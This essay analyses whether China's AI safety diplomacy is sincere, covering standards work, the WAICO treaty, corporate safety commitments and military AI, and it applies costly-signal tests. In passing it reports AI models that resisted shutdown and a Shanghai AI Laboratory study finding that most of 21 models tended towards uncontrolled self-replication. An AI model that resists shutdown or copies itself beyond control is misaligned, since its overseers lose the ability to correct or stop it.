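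The record in SC 42 mostly supports the less alarming account. The documents that Chinese experts have led cover data, performance tests and computing, except for one on control, which is vaguer than China's domestic policy. China also drew on an SC 42 guide for its own 2025 standard on managing AI risk. Europe has adopted the same guide, and SESEC expects much of European companies' work on the AI Act to count towards the Chinese assessment too.

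Chinese companies often see themselves as having to follow rules set by others. At the April 2026 meeting in Beijing, participants discussed how Chinese AI companies abroad struggled to adapt to foreign rules and international standards. The participants wanted better standards work mainly to help these companies enter foreign markets. European bodies evidently see some benefit in cooperating. CEN-CENELEC (2026), which represents Europe's standards organisations, describes talks with CESI and the Chinese mirror committee at WAIC in July 2026.

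Chinese companies have a much larger role in SC 42 than foreign companies had in drafting the first two parts of China's national standard for large AI models. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in drafting those parts. The standard helps implement the CAC's rules on generative AI.

Wong and Fedasiuk's argument is stronger for standards that spread through products rather than committee votes. They note that cheap, downloadable Chinese models are spreading quickly and could carry Chinese standards abroad. AI agents may be an early test of this. In 2026 China published seven guidance documents on how agents from different companies should find, identify and communicate with one another. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) reports that CESI and its partners then released Chinese and English versions in Shanghai, with free software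 for implementing them.

If enough foreign developers used that software, a Chinese design could become common without a vote in SC 42. Most of the design concerns routine engineering, and its designers intended it to work with existing foreign systems. But two of the seven documents cover assigning and managing agents' identities. Whoever ran an identity system could learn a good deal about what agents do and for whom, so foreign governments would have reason to ask who controls the records.

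## Is China's participation genuine or symbolic?

Since 2023 China has signed or written many international statements on AI. In November 2026 it became the first country to ratify the treaty for a new AI organisation, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Very little of this has required China to give up anything it wanted. Its participation looks sincere where cooperation also brings development or influence, but there is much less evidence about what it would do if safety conflicted with either.

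### Three readings

On the most sceptical reading, China's official texts are public relations. Sceptics made this case in 2023, when some people in the West hoped China's new rules on generative AI meant it might join a treaty to limit the technology. A country can strictly regulate nuclear power stations without intending to give up nuclear weapons, and China could likewise control what chatbots tell its citizens while trying to win the AI race. Chinese scientists who work with foreigners also know which phrases their partners like to hear. A scientist would sound absurd asking a Politburo member to slow down a national priority while the United States was restricting China's chip supply.

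Some of the sceptics' claims no longer hold up. Chinese work on frontier safety has grown quickly, Zheng Nanning has briefed the Politburo on AI, and the national safety framework now describes models that resisted shutdown. But nothing has disproved the sceptics' main prediction, that China would not accept limits on its own progress. Nobody has seriously tested it either, because the United States has not offered China a treaty that would limit both countries.

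MIRI presents the best-known collection of evidence for the opposite view, that China genuinely wants to cooperate on safety. Several of the statements come from China's top leaders. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said countries should agree on a global framework "as soon as possible". In his 2026 Shanghai speech, Xi also called for measures "to forestall loss of control".

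What China does at home strengthens the case that its participation is sincere. Samm Sacks (2026), a China specialist at the think tank New America, argued in a November column for the Financial Times that Westerners overlook the range of Chinese views on AI. Sacks accepts that information control is central to Chinese regulation. But she points to a CAC-linked September report on frontier risks, which covers risks from attacks on power and transport systems to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI and recommends evaluating systems before release.

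A third possibility is that China participates sincerely but cares more about influence and development than safety. Its diplomats would then mean what they say about AI, but most of what they say is about access to the technology. In July 2024, for example, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Wong and Fedasiuk warn that China can gain diplomatically from such work even if its engagement has been "more performative than substantive".

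If this strategic reading is right, China will spend real money and effort on AI cooperation, mostly where it wins friends, markets or a say in the rules. If its participation is symbolic, it will make little effort anywhere. If safety is its main motive, it will sometimes accept a loss to make AI safer.

### Why cost matters

A costly signal is an action whose drawbacks would deter an insincere actor, so taking it is evidence of intent. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about AI safety, and that a sincere government would sign a vague declaration 95% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time. A signature then raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to only about 51%.

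Suppose the government lets foreign inspectors test its unreleased models. If 40% of sincere governments would do this but only 5% of insincere ones, the probability that it is sincere rises from 50% to 89%. If it refuses, the probability falls only to 39%, because most sincere governments would refuse too. These numbers are invented, but they show why the absence of a hard-to-fake signal is weaker evidence than its presence.

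Even a costly action does not reveal the motive behind it. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston studied how China behaved in arms-control and regional security bodies between 1980 and 2000. He distinguished three processes that can lead a newcomer to follow a group's norms:

- **Mimicking.** The newcomer copies the group's language and procedures because that is the easiest way to operate in an unfamiliar setting. After China joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980, it had to train specialists and learn how to write working papers.
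- **Social pressure.** The government goes along with the group to win praise or avoid isolation, without changing its mind. Johnston calls this "social influence".
- **Persuasion.** Officials come to believe in the norm and follow it even when nobody is watching. Johnston found signs of this among Chinese diplomats who attended Southeast Asia's regional security forum and came to value multilateral talks.

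The nuclear test ban shows how much social pressure can achieve. By 1996 China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve an American advantage. China signed anyway, and Johnston thinks an important reason was that it didn't want to be blamed for wrecking a popular treaty. China has announced no tests since. American officials have accused it of testing secretly, which it denies. Like the United States, it has never ratified the treaty.

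A government can therefore keep a burdensome promise that it made mainly for its image. Mimicking can also have lasting effects, because the specialists a country trains to attend meetings may later argue for the norm at home. The scholars who founded CnAISDA could do this even if the government backed them only to gain a place in international discussions.

Together these ideas suggest five tests for a Chinese commitment on AI:

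- **Cost.** Did China give up anything it wanted?
- **Adoption at home.** Do Chinese developers face the same demand that China makes abroad? Mimicking alone would produce the right words at international meetings and little else.
- **Enforcement.** Does anybody who breaks the promise pay a price?
- **Outside checking.** Can someone independent find out whether China or its companies keep the promise? A government that responds only to social pressure has less reason to behave where nobody can look.
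- **Consistency.** Does the promise survive when it conflicts with growth, security or the rivalry with the United States?

### Declarations and action plans

In November 2023 China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of the first international AI safety summit. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm and that such risks call for international cooperation, but they did not commit to any specific restrictions.

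The Bletchley Declaration is only a political statement, so signing it required little of China, and a refusal would have attracted more attention. At later summits, China's government did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024 but did sign the statement in Paris in February 2025. These later summits also focused more on economic benefits.

China wrote the Global AI Governance Initiative itself, so the text is a better guide to its priorities than a jointly negotiated statement. The October 2023 initiative calls for human control of AI and supports talks at the UN on an international institution to govern it. It also opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development, a criticism of American export controls. The initiative therefore combines proposals that might make the world safer with demands that serve China's own interests.

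The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan followed the same approach in more detail and called for a widely recognised safety framework. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists two newer plans, an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, among the results of that July's conference. The conference drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations. Frequent new plans keep China prominent, but they make it harder to tell whether anyone carried out the earlier ones.

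Some of the language has reached Chinese institutions. In September 2025, five months after Xi called for AI emergency response systems, TC260 published guidelines for them. According to Concordia AI, the guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and tell companies how to prepare, contain the damage and report to regulators. They could be useful in a serious accident, but they deal mainly with harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and do not mention loss of control.

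Binding law has changed less. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article promising better monitoring of AI risks and stronger oversight. According to Concordia AI, the article creates no new obligations for developers.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most substantial project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li proposed it in July 2025, and its structure and timetable were still unclear that autumn. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 31.

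Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on November 6. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China's early ratification showed its "sincere willingness", in remarks Xinhua carried in Chinese. Ratification is a more serious step than another declaration, but it is weak evidence that China is sincere about safety, because China proposed the organisation and will host it, so it has the most to gain.

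China's spending is real but modest so far. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years. He also announced cooperation centres with the African Union and with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The training amounts to about 1,000 places a year, which China can easily afford.

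WAICO's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The official summaries of the agreement mention no power to inspect laboratories, investigate accidents or limit dangerous models. The first signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy.

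Many poorer countries want help with capacity building, so China's focus on it is not necessarily a distraction from safety. Graylin and colleagues describe more than 1,500 submissions to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva ten days before the signing. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, but governments prioritized capacity building. China is offering other governments what they asked for, which is good diplomacy and may also help them.

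It is harder to explain why China needed a separate organisation, WAICO, when it says the UN should play the central role. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said in 2025 that WAICO could complement the UN's work. Critics think China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the Asia Society contributors, concludes that the critics are right about intent but that the substance of WAICO's programme fits well with the UN's plans, which is close to the strategic reading.

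WAICO's first work programme will be better evidence than its founding speeches. A shared system for reporting AI accidents, including Chinese ones, would suggest that members take safety seriously. A programme of only training courses and computing projects would fit the strategic reading better.

### What companies promised and published

Chinese companies have made safety promises at home and abroad. Zhipu joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that governments and companies announced in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below the limit. Taken literally, this commitment would seriously constrain a company.

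According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025, and compliance was patchy worldwide. The worldwide pattern makes the Chinese record less unusual, but signing commitments without fulfilling them is still weak evidence of sincerity.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the first version of the domestic safety commitments in December 2024. China Media Project points out that ten of them also contributed to the March 2025 testing standard, which puts violations of core socialist values first on its list of risks. A company could therefore keep its promise to test for *anquan* while spending most of its effort on political content. The overlap does not prove that the companies ignored other dangers, since the standard covers those too.

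A company's signature on the commitments is evidently a poor guide to how open it will be. DeepSeek signed them in 2024 but, according to AI Frontiers, was absent when they were reissued in July 2025. It later commissioned an outside assessment from Concordia AI.

SemiAnalysis found that published safety results are still rare. Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with government rules and gave little priority to loss of control. Several of his contacts said American chip restrictions made this worse, because laboratories short of computing power cut back on testing. The argument is plausible, but it is convenient for companies that want more chips and does not explain why they withhold results they already have.

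Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, was more optimistic. He saw a growing network of institutes that study and test advanced models, and repeated a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference but focused on different groups. Chinese safety institutes can become much more capable while the companies they would need to check hardly change.

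The Shanghai AI Laboratory can test frontier models well partly because it builds its own, but that also makes it a competitor of the companies it tests. Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to a private company's model before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval.

There are smaller signs of caution. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, in which some users get the model before others. A company can lose customers by delaying access, so this would be a modest costly signal if safety was the reason. But companies also stage releases when they are short of computing power or want publicity.

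China can impose real burdens on its companies when it wants to. New rules on companion chatbots, which people use as virtual friends or partners, aim to prevent self-harm and suicide. Sacks says the rules worried many of the firms she met in the summer of 2026. Some firms removed their AI agents from app stores rather than risk breaking the rules. In September, the Supreme People's Court also ruled that people who make or sell AI systems can be liable for the harm they cause.

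Those measures are evidence against the idea that Chinese AI regulation is only about protecting the Party. They also make the lack of binding rules on frontier models more significant. China has written a rule strict enough to make companies withdraw products, but so far it has chosen not to write one for loss of control.

### Military AI

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Ma called for AI to remain under human control at all times and urged the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

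The nuclear agreement is sensible and probably didn't require either country to give up much, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It includes no way to verify that either side complies. It could still be useful if it gives officers in both countries a reason to object to later proposals for more automation.

China's position on autonomous weapons is less restrictive than it sounds. In a 2022 paper for UN talks in Geneva, China described an "unacceptable" weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this description would leave China free to build most of the autonomous weapons that armies find useful.

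China has also avoided several broader statements. It endorsed the call to action from the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States declined to sign. China abstained when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

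China's restraint is most limited on military AI, where it would directly affect military power. The United States and Russia have also resisted binding rules, so China could put itself at a disadvantage by making concessions. That is an understandable reason not to make them, but it means that China's statements on military AI are weak evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety.

### The five tests applied

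The ratings below are judgements based on the public record as of early December 2026.

| Commitment | Cost | Adoption at home | Enforcement | Outside checking | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Very low | Similar ideas in voluntary guidance | None | None | Largely untested |
| Global AI Governance Initiative and action plans | Low | Partial, mostly voluntary | None | Outsiders can compare the texts with Chinese rules | Mixed |
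| WAICO | Modest, and repaid in influence | Treaty ratified | No known powers | No known powers | Too early to judge |
| Company commitments and evaluations | Low so far | Voluntary | None known | Growing, mainly for released models | Weak |
| Positions on military AI | Low | Mostly secret | None | Almost none | Weak on autonomous weapons |

The second row is mixed partly because China opposes barriers to technology in its initiatives, but its regulators have reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. If they did so for safety reasons, China would be accepting an argument it usually rejects when Americans make it.

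None of the five commitments requires much sacrifice from China or is strongly enforced. That rules out the strongest case for genuine participation, which is that China has already shown it will make sacrifices for AI safety. But if its participation were only symbolic, it would be hard to explain why officials have spent years on domestic guidance, incident procedures and tests that few foreigners read. In Johnston's terms, China has moved beyond mimicking, and some of its experts are clearly persuaded. It is less clear whether the leaders who would have to approve a limit requiring real sacrifice are persuaded too.

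China's sincerity may also matter less than the debate suggests. Graylin thinks sceptics are right about China's motives but wrong to conclude that cooperation is pointless. He cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid dangerous encounters although neither trusted the other. Several of his Chinese contacts, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such an agreement would be valuable even if China joined only for prestige, as long as inspectors could see enough to catch a violation.

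### Judging promises without independent critics

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model before publishing enough information about its safety. A campaign group organised the letter, and journalists reported it. Google disputed the accusation, but outsiders learned what the company had promised, what it had published and where the two might differ.

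A Chinese group would struggle to run a similar campaign against Zhipu. Researchers writing for a foreign publication made the criticism that Chinese companies had not fulfilled the same commitments. They could see that a company had not published a framework, but were less likely to hear from an employee that it had written one and then ignored it.

The limits on dissent also make Chinese support for official policy harder to interpret. If an expert would praise a new safety plan whether or not it worked, the praise is no evidence that it does. An endorsement is stronger evidence when the expert could safely have refused to give it. For the same reason, a lack of complaints about a Chinese laboratory is not a sign that it keeps its promises.

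Other sources of evidence can partly replace critics. Foreign researchers can test open Chinese models and disclose incidents, as they did with Kimi K3. In one study, the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that more than half of 21 models tended towards uncontrolled self-replication in at least some situations. Anyone who reads Chinese can also check whether an international promise has become a domestic rule.

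This evidence is in some respects better than a critic's opinion, because other researchers can repeat a test. But only insiders are likely to reveal that managers overruled a safety team or that regulators ignored a report.

### The consistency test applied to the United States

The United States also signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Days earlier, President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the next month the United States refused to sign the Paris statement that China signed.

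The United States has clearly been less consistent than China. At the Security Council meeting where Ma called for a global consensus, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. A year later, Trump agreed to discuss AI risks directly with China.

The Biden administration may have been sincere in 2023, but American voters replaced it with a government that had different priorities. Because a country can break a promise its leaders meant, consistency is better evidence of reliability than of sincerity. Xi has led China throughout this period and has kept to much the same language, but this has been easier because China's promises have not yet forced a difficult choice.

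American unreliability could also explain China's caution. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. A Chinese government that sincerely feared losing control of AI would still hesitate to slow its own laboratories if it expected the next American president to abandon the deal.
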